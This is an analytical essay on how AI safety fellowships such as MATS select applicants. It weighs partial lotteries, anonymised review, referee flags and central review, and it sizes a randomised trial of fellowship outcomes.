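The main danger of a lottery is drawing from too wide a pool. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, used 10,625 papers rejected by a leading machine-learning conference to simulate ways of filling a few extra places. Papers with the next-highest average scores later ranked 6.6 to 10.7 percentile points higher for citations than papers drawn at random from all those rejected, though Wang could find citation records for only about 70% of the papers. A draw among near-equals should lead to a much smaller loss.

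*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that even a lottery limited to good proposals may pick one over another that is clearly better, if everyone above the threshold has the same chance. Lotteries with fixed bands also create new cutoffs. If proposals scoring 7 to 9 have a 30% chance, a fall from 7.00 to 6.99 removes that chance. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) proposes a chance that rises steadily with the score. If it rose from zero at 7 to certainty at 9, a fall of 0.01 within that range would lower the chance by half a percentage point.

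Fellowships are closer to jobs than to grants, and institutions don't use lotteries for hiring or promotion, according to *Assessment lotteries* (2026), guidance from CoARA, a coalition for reforming research assessment. A mentor would reasonably object to supervising a stranger chosen by lottery, but a random draw between two candidates the mentor already wants is easier to accept.

### Hiding names and widening access

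Experiments with blind review suggest that hiding names stops reviewers from rewarding status directly, but it also hides useful evidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues warn that anonymous review favours people who write good proposals over people who carry them out well, and that reviewers in a small field can often guess whose laboratory a proposal comes from. AI safety is such a field. Fellowship applications also consist largely of a CV, which would have little left in it without employers, coauthors and earlier programmes.

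A funder can give less weight to the applicant and more to the proposal. The Australian Research Council assigns 70% of its score to the proposal and 30% to the researcher. A fellowship could also have reviewers score a work sample before they open the CV. This would hide names during the first reading, when they probably matter most, and mentors could still check an applicant's record later.

Remote and part-time programmes help people who can't leave a job or move to Berkeley or London. But unpaid ones, such as SPAR, still favour applicants with savings, and if selectors for competitive fellowships come to expect such a programme on every CV, applicants will have to compete for one more credential. No study appears to have measured whether these programmes make access to later fellowships more equal.

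Adding mentors is the most direct way to create places, though it costs money and may mean accepting weaker mentors. The extra places don't always fill. *MATS mentor selection*, an account of the winter 2024–25 programme, reports that some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them. Status also affected the supply of mentors, as MATS accepted one late mentor application because the applicant was very prominent in the field.

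Central review might weaken the influence of personal contacts, because no mentor controls the first stages. One enthusiastic judge may not know better than a group. Wang found that rejected papers with one unusually keen reviewer later did no better than papers drawn at random, after adjusting for the average score. But a mentor has to work with the person chosen and knows what the project needs. The MATS fellowship found in its selection data that interpretability streams valued mathematics and research skills, while streams on controlling AI systems put more weight on software engineering and soft skills, so a single score can't suit both.

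Mentors' ratings of fellows didn't visibly improve when MATS introduced some central review in the cohort before summer 2026, though these ratings are a crude measure. Central review can also replace several independent readings of an application with one. Nearly two thirds of the summer 2026 applicants never reached a stream, so any who were wrongly rejected in the central stages lost their chance at every stream at once.

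### Should reviewers see who has a referee in the field?

MATS now faces this kind of choice over whether to show mentors more prominently which applicants have a referee at an AI safety organisation. The MATS analysis of references recommends doing so, because streams ranked those applicants far more often than others. But when MATS tried to predict mentors' later ratings of fellows, knowing who had such a referee did not improve on predictions from reviewers' existing scores.

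There is a reasonable case for the flag. Mentors can already read the references, so the flag would only save them time. Letters from people who know the field may also be more reliable. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) found that, in economics PhD admissions, referees who wrote several letters had more influence than those who wrote one, and their evaluations were also more informative. A researcher who has supervised many newcomers can compare an applicant with the others. The flag might still help to distinguish among applicants, since MATS could test it only on people it had already admitted.

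The case against making the flag prominent is that mentors would count the same evidence twice, because reviewers have already given applicants with an AI safety referee credit for their motivation and experience. This would further disadvantage applicants who had never met anyone in the field. The performance data are also too weak to justify singling out applicants with an AI safety referee. Nine fellows had a referee from a science or engineering field outside AI, and nobody proposes to highlight them, although their lead in ratings (7.90 against 7.38) was larger than that of the 32 fellows with an AI safety referee. With only nine fellows, that lead may be chance.

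The case against the flag seems stronger, because the flag saves a mentor only a few seconds. MATS could learn more from these references by asking every referee how many researchers they have supervised and where the applicant ranks among them. It could also test the flag by showing it to a random half of the streams. If those streams ranked well-connected applicants more often, and the extra fellows did no better than others, the flag would be producing a Matthew effect in the strict sense.

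### A trial that a fellowship could run

A draw among near-equal applicants would also provide the evidence the field lacks. Each stream would first name the people it clearly wanted, then a group it would be equally happy to take. A computer would fill the remaining places at random from that group. Three years later, staff would check which of the winners and losers had paid work in AI safety.

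Suppose that half of the losers have such work and the fellowship raises the share to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385.

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and the chosen chance of detecting an effect. The total is about 770 people, but it depends on what happens after the draw.

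| Situation | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% of losers and 60% of winners employed | 385 |
| 70% of losers and 80% of winners employed | 290 |
| As in the first row, but staff can't trace a fifth of each group | 480 |
| As in the first row, but a quarter of losers later get an equivalent fellowship | 680 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, since good applicants keep applying. Their later success reduces the expected difference from 10 points to 7.5, and detecting a smaller difference takes far more people.

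A programme the size of MATS would need several rounds to recruit 385 people to each group. If it awarded half of its 126 places outright and drew lots among 126 people for the other 63, recruitment would take about six rounds, or two years. Results would come three years later. If mentors judged candidates close enough to draw lots for only 20 places a round, recruitment would take more than six years, and several fellowships would need to pool their applicants.

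Trials of funding are often slow because they need many applications. In *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2024) worked through the design of a trial comparing lotteries with ordinary panels in British health research. It would need 1,320 applications, which a single large funder would take 7.3 years to collect. Their design can measure results only for funded projects. Fellowship organisers can also follow the applicants who lose the draw, so everyone in it counts towards the sample.

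The trial would cost little because the places exist anyway. Tracing all 770 people would take one staff member about five months if each person took an hour. Staff should search equally hard for both groups, since applicants who lost the draw have less reason to answer the programme's emails. They should also settle the definition of AI safety work before the first draw.

The result would apply only to people near the cutoff. It would also depend on whether the programme tells rejected applicants in their letter that a draw decided the outcome. If they know this, fewer may be discouraged, and the difference between the groups will mostly reflect what the fellowship itself provides. The programme could check within a year how many rejected applicants had applied again.
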